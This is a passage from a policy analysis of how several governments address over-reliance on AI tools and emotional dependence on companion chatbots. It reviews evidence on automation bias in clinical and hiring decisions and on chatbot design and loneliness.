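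| Planned UK measure on chatbots | Whom it protects | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal-content duties for standalone chatbots | All users | Consultation until 26 January 2027; regulations to follow that year |
| No access to sexualised or romantic chatbots | Under-18s | Announced in June 2026 |
| Compulsory breaks | Under-18s | Announced in July 2026; experts to advise on length and frequency |
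| Action on harmful mental health advice | Children | Options under review, including bans on some services |

There is little evidence for compulsory breaks. In the consultation, 80% of respondents to the full questionnaire, and 68% of those aged 16 to 21 who answered the children's version, saw particular risks in chatbots that mimic friendship. These people chose to respond, so the figures are better evidence of their concern than of how often children become dependent. The government's trials with about 300 teenagers tested limits on social media, not on chatbots. The government has decided to regulate in this area before completing the kind of study that its general approach calls for.

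The plans also treat teenagers' autonomy inconsistently. Users aged 16 and 17 will be able to turn off the overnight social media curfew, because DSIT wants to recognise their growing independence. But it describes chatbot breaks as mandatory for all under-18s. DSIT may think a simulated friend is harder to leave than a video feed, but it does not make that argument.

How a company describes its chatbot also affects whether the UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), can act on it. The MHRA has authority over chatbots that companies claim can diagnose, treat or manage a mental health condition. That would include a chatbot sold as therapy for loneliness-related depression, but probably not the same chatbot sold as a friend.

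Ofcom is studying AI companions even though it cannot regulate many of them. Its research found that about two thirds of UK adults and eight in ten children use chatbots, and that both groups turn to them for companionship (Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026)). Ofcom published this research in November, on the same day as its discussion paper *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), which covers what AI companions could mean for online safety. It has said that any change to its powers is for the government and Parliament to decide.

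### Guidance for officials and an institute without powers

For civil servants, the government relies mainly on guidance. The AI Playbook for the UK Government, which the Government Digital Service published in February 2025, asks officials to understand AI's limitations and to keep meaningful human control at the right stages. It is not law and creates no duties for private companies. But if an AI system effectively decides someone's benefit claim, the data-protection rules apply to the department as they would to a bank.

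The AI Security Institute, which employs over a hundred technical experts, examines what advanced models can do. It also studies, partly through experiments, how the models influence people's beliefs and how users come to rely on them emotionally. It cannot order a company to change a product, which some officials regard as an advantage. Constantin cites a report in *The Guardian* that these officials fear the institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created.

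Early access is useful for studying what a model can do, but less useful for studying dependence, which may take months to develop. Companies hold the best evidence of dependence, and the institute, unlike the US Federal Trade Commission, cannot order them to hand it over. That might change under a clause the government proposed in October, which would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). But the clause is part of a cyber security bill, so officials may have little interest in using it to study dependence.

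### Singapore on agents and automation bias

Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026. It covers AI agents, which produce answers and also carry out tasks such as making a payment or updating a customer database. The framework is voluntary, and the law firm CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes it as a best-practice guide.

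*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement from the digital ministry (MDDI), defines automation bias as placing too much trust in a system that "has performed reliably in the past". The ministry expects agents to make this bias worse. The definition fits the triage nurses well because it attributes their trust to the tool's good record rather than to laziness or ignorance. But it is narrower than the usual meaning, which also covers deferring to a new, untested system because it looks authoritative.

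Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI has four steps: assess risks and limit what agents may do, make people accountable at critical points, apply technical controls, and help end users act responsibly through transparency and training (Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations*). The second is the most relevant to over-reliance. According to Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*, organisations should divide responsibility clearly among decision-makers, product teams and security teams, and use contracts to do the same with outside firms. They should also set checkpoints at which an agent needs a person's approval.

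Suppose the hospital replaces its triage tool with an agent that also orders scans and assigns beds. A nurse who had to approve every order would soon be clicking "confirm" without checking again, so the hospital would do better to require approval only for a few serious actions, such as sending a patient home. Because the agent would then do everything else without approval, the first step, limiting its powers, is at least as important as the checkpoint.

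The framework covers agents that organisations deploy, so it offers little guidance on AI companionship. Someone could become deeply attached to a chatbot that never makes a payment or changes a record. Naming an accountable person also doesn't show whether that person catches errors, which an organisation would have to test for itself.

### South Korea's law on high-impact AI

South Korea has made human oversight a legal duty. Its AI Basic Act and implementing decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI, which may significantly affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights in listed fields, including health care, recruitment and loan screening. CSET's English translation of the act, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment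 of Trust*, also lists student assessment and decisions by public institutions.

According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a company that supplies high-impact AI must provide "a mechanism for human intervention and supervision". It must also give a "meaningful explanation" of results, prepare a plan to protect users, and document what it has done. Before offering the product, it must make efforts to assess the effects on fundamental rights, though it can meet this duty without completing an assessment.

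The Act may put little pressure on the hospital. Shin & Kim, a Korean law firm, translate one of the two regulated roles as "AI deployer". The EU uses that term for whoever uses the AI at work, but Shin & Kim define the Korean role as someone who "provides AI products or services" using a developer's AI. A Korean hospital that bought a triage tool and used it internally might therefore count as a customer. The software company would then have a duty to make supervision possible, but nobody would have a duty under the Act to give nurses time for it. Much depends on how officials interpret the roles. The National Information Society Agency, a public body, published guidelines on high-impact AI on the day the Act took effect (DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*).

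Enforcement in South Korea has been gentle so far. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the science ministry refused to suspend the duties but promised to enforce them flexibly and temporarily suspend fines. Civil society groups had called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry said it would harm competitiveness (Lee, 2025, *S. Korea: Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash*). The groups' criticism is fair while companies face no fines, but the law can still shape products that take years to develop.

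Companion chatbots are not on the high-impact list. The Act requires companies to tell users when a service uses generative AI, but a lonely adult using a companion chatbot already knows this. The list's final clause lets the government add other fields by decree if they significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights. The government could use this clause to add companion services without a new law, but the human supervision required for high-impact AI would be poorly suited to private conversations.

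### Japan's guidelines for business

Japan also has an AI law, the AI Promotion Act, but it sets out principles and has no penalties, according to the software vendor TIMEWELL. The AI Guidelines for Business are more detailed. Two ministries updated them to version 1.2 on 31 March 2026 (Kitahama Partners' *Newsletter (AI, Blockchain, IoT)* (2026)). An official outline, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *AI Guidelines for Business*, says companies should "voluntarily take the necessary countermeasures across the entire lifecycle".

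The guidelines build on Japan's "Social Principles of Human-Centric AI". Since the first version in April 2024, their human-centred principle has called for businesses to watch for excessive dependence on AI, including automation bias, and to take measures against it. It has also called for them not to develop or use AI to improperly manipulate people's decisions or emotions. This covers more of the problem than the Singaporean or Korean texts do. But the guidelines' example of excessive dependence is automation bias, so a company could easily take that passage to be about bad decisions and overlook a customer who has withdrawn from his friends.

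Training is one of the remedies in Japan's AI Guidelines for Business. Version 1.1, from 2025, called it essential to provide training that helps people understand AI's characteristics, "including its limitations", according to Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025). Version 1.2 covers AI agents and, according to TIMEWELL, introduces a staged form of human involvement. The main text sets out principles, and nine appendices explain how to apply them, with examples of AI systems and how companies might govern them (Minoda (2026), in *Japan's AI Guidelines for Business*).

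This format lets ministries revise the guidelines every year as products change. It also lets a company follow the chapters on security and ignore the passage on dependence without breaking any rule. The principle does not set a level at which dependence becomes excessive, so even a conscientious company would have to choose its own.

### Two scales

South Korea has the most binding framework of the four, although suspended fines weaken it. Singapore and Japan have the most voluntary ones. The UK's approach is mixed, because its data-protection and online-safety rules are law, its guidance for officials is not, and its institute issues no rules.

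The second scale runs from concern about wrong decisions to concern about attachment. Singapore and South Korea are firmly at the first end. Japan is slightly closer to the attachment end because its guidelines mention emotional manipulation. The UK is the closest, although its existing law mainly addresses automated decisions and harmful content. The compulsory chatbot break is the clearest binding rule on attachment that any of the four countries has promised, but it will not apply to adults.

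## Does human oversight prevent over-reliance?

The EU and South Korea legally require a person to oversee the AI systems they consider most dangerous. NIST also recommends oversight, but it treats the person overseeing the system as a possible source of error. This disagreement is partly about facts, so experiments can help resolve it.

The argument for oversight is that AI tools make mistakes their makers cannot fully prevent, and a competent reviewer should recognise some of them. If she also has the time, authority and motivation to correct those mistakes, she will, and fewer people will be harmed than if the tool acted alone.

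All of these premises have to hold at once. A triage nurse who spots an error won't correct it if she is afraid of her manager, and having plenty of time doesn't help a nurse who can't tell a bad ranking from a good one. Suppose nurses can detect 80% of the tool's errors, have the time and authority to act on 80%, and are motivated to act on 80%. If these chances are independent, the nurses will correct only about half of the errors.

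### Two error rates

Testing the argument requires two measures. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that a person accepts, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right outputs that a person rejects. A policy can easily lower one rate while raising the other.

Suppose again that the triage tool ranks 95 patients in 100 correctly. The nurses accept four of its five wrong rankings and reject one of the 95 right ones. The hospital then adds a stern warning to the screen, and the nurses become more suspicious of every ranking, right or wrong. For simplicity, assume that nurses who reject a wrong ranking always choose the right one instead, and that nurses who reject a right ranking always choose a wrong one.

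| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rankings accepted, out of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Over-reliance rate | 80% | 40% |
| Right rankings rejected, out of 95 | 1 | 10 |
| Under-reliance rate | 1% | 11% |
| Patients ranked correctly, out of 100 | 95 | 88 |

The warning halves over-reliance, but seven more patients get the wrong ranking. If the tool is right with probability *p*, the over-reliance rate is *o* and the under-reliance rate is *u*, the share of patients ranked correctly is *p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*). At 95% accuracy, a one-point rise in under-reliance cancels out a 19-point fall in over-reliance. The same warning would help if the tool were much less accurate. At 60% accuracy, it would raise the number of correct rankings from about 67 to 78.

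Counting all errors equally can also mislead. If the two extra errors the nurses caught involved heart attacks, and the nine new ones involved sprained ankles that a doctor saw too early, the hospital might reasonably keep the warning.

Published figures often use denominators other than the number of wrong AI outputs. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial with pathologists in which harmful adoption of a wrong AI output occurred in 12 of 5,264 readings, or 0.2%. The AI was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264 readings, so the harm rate among wrong outputs was 10%. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI. Because this figure is a share of errors, it does not measure how often the clinicians accepted a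 wrong output.

### Whether people spot the errors

Some of the clearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers plant errors in AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. About 70% of participants used the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

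That comparison overstates the harm somewhat, because the other group had correct advice. For safety, the relevant comparison is between bad advice and no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy below baseline.

Experience reduces over-reliance but does not prevent it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with a simulated AI. The AI was right on the first ten, to build credibility, and wrong on 12 of the next 40. When its suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports a smaller gap between experts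 and amateurs in a teaching task. When the AI's label was wrong, tutors also answered wrongly 66.0% of the time and online crowdworkers 75.5%.

Some of the people counted in these figures would have made the same mistake without AI. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* by having 46 physicians answer dermatology questions before seeing an AI system's answer and its sources. The analysis covered only cases where following the AI could change the result. Physicians who started with the right answer gave it up for the AI's wrong one in 17 of 48 cases (35%). Those who started with a wrong answer failed to adopt the AI's right one in 36% of cases. The physicians often made both kinds of error, so they were not deferring blindly to the AI.

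The AI still raised the physicians' overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, but that was no higher than the AI's accuracy alone. Oversight is supposed to improve on the AI's own answers, and the physicians' review did not.

The best counter-evidence comes from intensive care. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), 228 US critical care physicians considered difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Those who saw a single AI-recommended treatment chose an optimal one in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the AI. Many physicians adjusted poor advice rather than accepting or ignoring it, for example by choosing a slightly different dose of fluids, and those adjustments were often improvements.

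Physicians chose optimally 56.3% of the time with AI and 47.1% without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment is good evidence that physicians can resist a weak tool, but less good evidence that they benefit from having one.

The two results are compatible. The sepsis physicians were better than the AI at the cases in front of them, while the dermatology AI was generally better than the physicians checking it. Overseers seem to add most when they are better at the task than the tool. But a hospital usually buys a triage tool because it outperforms the staff on average, so the nurses have to find errors in work that is usually better than their own. The sepsis AI had also looked better than clinicians across 6,928 past patients and did worse only in some kinds of complex case. So a hospital could tell nurses which patients the tool handles badly and ask them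 to concentrate on those.

There is less evidence from ordinary clinical work. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, a statistical classifier could not reliably tell which notes came from doctors who had a chatbot's assessment. This suggests that the doctors were not simply copying it. Since the researchers planted no errors, the trial does not show whether the doctors would have caught one.

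### Time, authority and motivation

Most of these experiments gave participants full authority and no queue of waiting patients, so they cannot show how often employers deny overseers the time or power to act. Interviews offer some clues. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in emergency care, a trainee surgeon said of real cases, "I may be more afraid to go against what the AI says". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding a system should not harm the careers of staff whose employer measures them by throughput.

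*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that tested motivation more directly. The experiment, for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, involved 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. A third had no AI, a third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had, so nobody needed to detect the discrimination.

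Participants were as likely to follow the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as the fair one. Without AI, they favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference, while the generic AI led them to discriminate against women and against Italian applicants.

Gaudeul and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the participants showed algorithmic aversion rather than automation bias. Even when the AI strongly preferred one applicant, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. They were too willing to override the AI overall but not willing enough to override its discrimination, so a hospital or bank that counted overrides would have missed the problem.

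The payments probably contributed to this result. Participants earned more when their chosen applicant did well at arithmetic or repaid more money, but nothing extra for being fair. This made the experiment a hard test of whether people would act fairly, though real recruiters often face similar incentives. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

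People can also reject AI recommendations for bad reasons. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) found that participants rejected AI recommendations in favour of their own worse judgements, and linked this to concern about their image. This concern would increase overrides without improving safety.

### Explanations, warnings and deciding first

Explanations are the most popular remedy for over-reliance, but they often fail. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 US adults answered hard factual questions with help from an AI that was wrong half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

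| What came with the AI's answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 32.8% |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 21.8% |
| Sources | 68.2% | 26.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 76.9% | 20.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone made people less likely to accept wrong answers or reject right ones, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. Some of that difference may be because careful people click more.

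Sources were less helpful to Chanda and colleagues' physicians. They kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought a citation supported the AI's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no such support. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not control which citations looked convincing. But the difference between the two experiments makes sense, because the links in the other experiment were generally accurate and so tended to contradict a wrong answer, while a citation that merely concerns the right disease can make a wrong answer look well researched.

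Whether oversight prevents over-reliance seems to depend on how easily someone can check the AI's output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the output was easy compared with doing the whole task alone. If a triage screen showed which blood pressure reading had produced a ranking, a nurse could compare it with the monitor in seconds. A paragraph of fluent medical reasoning would take longer to check and might be more persuasive.

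Warnings about AI advice have a mixed record. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 crowdworkers answered law-school logic questions or estimated quantities, then saw advice from a language model and could change their answers. A standing reminder to verify the advice significantly improved the balance between good and bad reliance on the logic questions, but not on the estimates. The study cautions that people may learn to ignore such a reminder over time. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour, but this claim fits the results for the estimates better than those for the logic questions.

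Other remedies, such as a forced delay, make people work harder before they can accept an answer. The same crowdworker experiment tested a similar remedy, which gave people the reasoning but left them to work out the answer. They resisted bad advice more often, but on the estimates they also rejected more good advice, at least by the strictest measure. A delay may have the same weakness, since it gives a nurse time to think but no new information. *Is That Clear?* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that interventions that encourage deliberation can reduce over-reliance but get worse ratings from users. A vendor that relies on customer satisfaction scores may therefore remove effective features.

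Making the advice less direct did not help the sepsis physicians either. Those who saw only a list of treatments to avoid chose optimally in 42.9% of decisions, significantly less often than those who saw one recommendation. Many who saw the list said they would rather see what to do than what not to do. The researchers think the less direct advice may have taken more mental effort and drawn attention away from the patient.

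Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer has better support, and *Trusting the Tool* lists it among the measures that reduce over-reliance. It also records the person's initial judgment, which makes both error rates easier to measure. But it is not a complete solution, because Chanda and colleagues' physicians all answered first and still abandoned a third of their right answers when the AI was wrong. It also takes time. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) simulates this way of working and notes that the person has to work through every case without AI before consulting it on the uncertain ones. An emergency department that bought its tool to save time would lose much of the benefit.

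### Awareness of a bias and its removal

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that this does not explicitly require anyone to reduce the bias, and that a provider might treat it as a duty to display a notice. The trial in Pakistan suggests that a notice would achieve little, since 20 hours of training did not stop physicians from following planted errors. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may still have helped.

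Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the Act assigns the duty too narrowly. It mentions automation bias only in the provider's obligations, but fatigue, workload and accountability also cause the bias, and the deployer controls those factors. They think courts could plausibly read the deployer's duty to assign competent and well-supported overseers as covering automation bias too.

Enforcement would be difficult under either reading. A single accepted error does not prove bias, because the nurse may have looked carefully and agreed. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine records such as the time each decision took. A nurse who confirmed a hundred rankings at two seconds each would be easy to judge. Recruitment is harder because people disagree about the right answer, and without an agreed answer nobody can calculate an over-reliance rate. In one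 of their examples, a provider promises that its tool will select women at no less than 80% of the rate for men, and the tool picks three of ten women and four of ten men. The rate for women is only 75% of the rate for men, but the employer may still consider the selection fair.

They also warn that a provider could comply with the Act by making overseers doubt the system too much. Nurses would then reject good rankings, which would hurt the hospital and its patients rather than the provider.

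In the Act's defence, researchers do not yet know how to remove automation bias reliably, so providers and deployers could not comply with a law that required them to remove it. Laux and Ruschemeier accept that the science is uncertain. But Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, and they argue that if awareness is not enough, providers and deployers must take proportionate measures supported by evidence. They propose that the European standards now being drafted refer to current research on all the relevant biases, including aversion. That would be a modest improvement, because vendors could no longer rely on an explanation or a warning without considering whether it works.

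### Whether oversight rules make bad tools acceptable

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policies and found that they assumed people could oversee algorithms, although most of the evidence suggested otherwise. US judges, for instance, frequently overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, often in ways that harmed Black defendants.

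Green's more important claim is that oversight rules can do harm even when everyone follows them. They reassure the public that a flawed tool is safe and shift blame from the people who chose it to the people who use it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, even though he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A hospital could similarly blame the nurse who clicked "confirm", although its managers bought the triage tool and set staffing levels.

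The sepsis experiment partly answers Green's argument, since it shows experts overcoming bad advice. Green himself cites a study in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats effective oversight as something organisations can design, provided that errors are detectable, overseers can identify them and the available interventions work. This is a good answer to the claim that people cannot oversee AI, but not to Green's complaint that governments assume without checking that people can.

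*An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) notes that human oversight can also promote dignity, legitimacy and accountability. A patient may reasonably want a person to answer for a decision, even if that person makes it no more accurate. But this defence of oversight works only if the nurse can really change the ranking. If she confirms every ranking, the patient can blame her, but no person has considered the case.

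Green proposes that a government agency justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and obtain public approval before using it. For a public hospital, this would mean testing nurses with the triage tool before relying on them to correct it. Small hospitals could not afford their own trials, but a health ministry could run one and share the results. The proposal would slow the adoption of good tools as well as bad ones, which is a drawback if the tool outperforms unaided staff.

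### An experiment that could settle it

In these experiments, oversight failed most often because people did not detect errors. Physicians with time, authority and good intentions still accepted a substantial share of wrong advice. This finding is provisional because researchers have rarely tested people who lack time or authority. Lack of time or authority might be a more common cause of failure in a crowded emergency department.

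A better study would randomly assign emergency departments that use the same triage tool to one of three arrangements for a year. In the first, nurses would work as usual. In the second, they would have a guaranteed minute per patient and written protection from criticism for overriding the tool. In the third, they would enter their own ranking before seeing the tool's. Doctors who had not seen either ranking would later judge how urgent each case was. The researchers would record waiting times, harm to patients and both error rates, and compare each group's results with the tool's own rankings.

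The study would have to be large because researchers could not ethically plant dangerous errors in the care of real patients and would have to wait for the tool to make its own. At five errors per hundred patients, 10,000 patients in each group would produce about 500 errors per group. Researchers could plant errors in simulated cases during training. There they could also run the experiment that Chanda and colleagues call for, which varies the correctness of the advice and the quality of its citations separately.

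If protected time reduced over-reliance without a harmful rise in under-reliance, the EU would have good reason to set minimum conditions for review. If nurses with enough time still accepted the same errors, regulators should put more of the duty on the companies that design and test the tool. If the tool alone did as well as the nurses using it, governments could justify oversight only by the value of holding a person accountable for the decision.

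## Should the law protect adults from emotional dependence?

China forbids companies from inducing emotional dependence in users of any age. Most of the other governments protect only minors, require chatbots to disclose that they are AI, or have no rule on attachment. The choice affects many adults. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 33% of 2,028 UK adults surveyed had turned to AI for company, conversation or emotional support in the previous 12 months, and 4% did so daily. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts) reports that 31% of regular users of language models turned to them for personal and emotional support.

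### Attachment by design and attachment by choice

The case for a ban is that a lonely adult who chooses a chatbot does not choose the features that attach him to it. The company can compare many versions and keep the one that brings people back, while he sees only one and cannot tell why he misses it. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers typically train models on people's ratings of single conversations, which favors immediate appeal even though people may use the product for months. If the product also changes what he wants, his continued use is weak evidence that he would have chosen it had he known its effects. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* argues that US law should treat dependence as a risk at every age, because a product can foster it without producing any messages about self-harm.

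The first argument against a ban is that adults should be free to form attachments that others think are bad for them. The law does not stop people from spending every evening with a demanding friend or a television series. Chatbot users also know how they felt before they had the chatbot, and a regulator does not. Any test for dependence will catch some people whose attachment does them good, and taking a companion away can hurt them. When China's two largest AI platforms withdrew user-created characters in July, with ten days' notice, some users mourned characters modelled on dead relatives, according to Just Security. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) found similar grief among Character.AI users who had lost access to a chatbot.

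Both sides can accept a ban on deceiving users. It is harder to decide whether the law should protect a man who knows his companion is software, has not been deceived, and becomes dependent anyway. That depends partly on how much the software's design caused his dependence, which researchers can test.

### Four weeks with a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The 981 participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person a mode (text, neutral voice or emotionally engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal, impersonal or open-ended).

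For a given amount of daily use, people who used either voice, including the engaging one, ended the month less dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but also less dependent. These differences were small, and the evidence for them is weaker than ordinary randomised evidence because the researchers adjusted for time spent, and the voices themselves led people to talk for longer.

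More worryingly, people who used the chatbot more each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers accounted for how they had started. But the researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use, and those having a bad month may simply have talked to the chatbot more. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists the trial's registered questions, which concerned voice and topic, not time spent. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one at all helped or harmed people.

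Kirk and colleagues, who work at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested design more directly. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to produce five versions whose manner ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. The warm versions joked, simulated emotion and claimed to have had experiences. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 adults one version and one topic, either personal matters or UK policy. Participants discussed that topic with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table gives differences in points on scales from 0 to 100, except for emotional health.

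| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cold ones | Personal topics compared with policy |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Relying on the AI | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort in sharing personal information | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| Finding the AI helpful | No clear difference | −4.3 |
| Emotional health | No clear difference | Slightly worse |

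Warmth also made people six points sadder when conversations ended. That sadness grew over the month, while the warm versions' advantage in how engaging people found them shrank from 11 points to 4. Kirk and colleagues treat wanting something more while liking it less as an early sign of dependence, and 23% of participants showed this pattern. They estimate that one more person would show it for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when people also discussed personal matters.

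This is the best evidence that design causes attachment, but it does not show emotional dependence, which requires harm. After four weeks, the warm versions had neither improved nor worsened people's emotional and social health. A person could fit the pattern by becoming slightly sadder about stopping and enjoying the conversations slightly less, without having a problem.

The topic also raised reliance more than warmth did, which suggests that reliance depends on how people use a chatbot as well as how a company designs it. Some of that gap is unsurprising, because the measure of reliance includes acting on the AI's advice, and people have more use for advice about their own lives than about government policy.

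People became most attached to a moderately warm version of the model, while the warmest version put them off, so a ban on extreme behaviour would miss the designs that create the most attachment. Giving the model access to earlier conversations, which the EU's proposed KIDS Act would restrict for minors, mostly made no difference to these adults.

### Short-term relief and lasting loneliness

There is good evidence that companions help people in the short term. In a week-long study in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot, and less lonely than a control group on four of the seven days. The analysis included only people who completed every session, and those who dropped out may have enjoyed it less. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that companions have relieved loneliness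 more than YouTube or journaling, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. It also cites a six-week study in which a wellness-oriented companion improved students' wellbeing.

*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (University of British Columbia, 2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-year students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student each day, talking to a chatbot designed as a caring friend, or writing a one-sentence journal entry. Only those who texted a person became less lonely. The chatbot improved students' mood more than journaling did, but was no better at reducing loneliness.

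The comparison may have favoured the human partners. The review, in what appears to be a description of the same trial, notes that those students had met briefly in person beforehand. The UBC researchers suggest that companions could help isolated people, such as elderly adults, more than they help students with plenty of chances to meet others. The two trials' results are compatible if a chatbot relieves loneliness for an evening without changing how lonely a person generally is.

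Companion chatbots do not always create a habit. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared using a companion chatbot daily with playing word games daily. In a survey four weeks after the trial ended, 22% of the chatbot group said they had kept using it for at least a few days, while 62% of the word-game group had kept playing. In another small experiment, *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, friendly conversations with AI left people feeling no more dependent on chatbots than journaling did.

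These trials gave chatbots to people who had not necessarily wanted one, and lonely adults who seek one out may respond differently. Averages can also hide a minority who become badly dependent. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that negative posts rose sharply in a Reddit community for Character.AI users during outages, and that some people described symptoms of withdrawal.

### A year of use

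Dependence may take longer to develop than these trials lasted, and the longer-term evidence comes from surveys. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who stayed more engaged with chatbots had lower wellbeing, which was mainly associated with spending less time with people in person. But the second survey measured chatbot use and in-person contact at the same time, so it cannot show whether chatbots replaced users' friends or users turned to chatbots after losing friends. The associations were also small, and more than 60% of the original group did not return.

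*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months and found some evidence that each predicts the other. On a single question about emotional isolation, more social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later. On a broader and more stable measure, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict feeling less connected.

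The effects probably differ from person to person, as *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) concludes from earlier research. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among people with limited social networks who seek emotional support from AI companions. By contrast, *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that older people in Guangzhou who used AI for company were less lonely than those who did not, especially if they had few human connections. But among the users, those who were more emotionally dependent were lonelier. Neither study can establish cause. The Guangzhou results still support separating companionship from dependence, as China does by encouraging companion services for elderly people but forbidding companies to make them dependent.

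### Reminders and break prompts

Telling people that a chatbot is not human may do little for those who already know. In an opinion paper summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that some people confide in a chatbot because a machine will not judge them. Confiding tends to deepen attachment, so reminding them that it is a machine could strengthen the attachment the reminder is meant to weaken. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) found that disclosing more to a companion can increase dependence, which supports the link between confiding and attachment.

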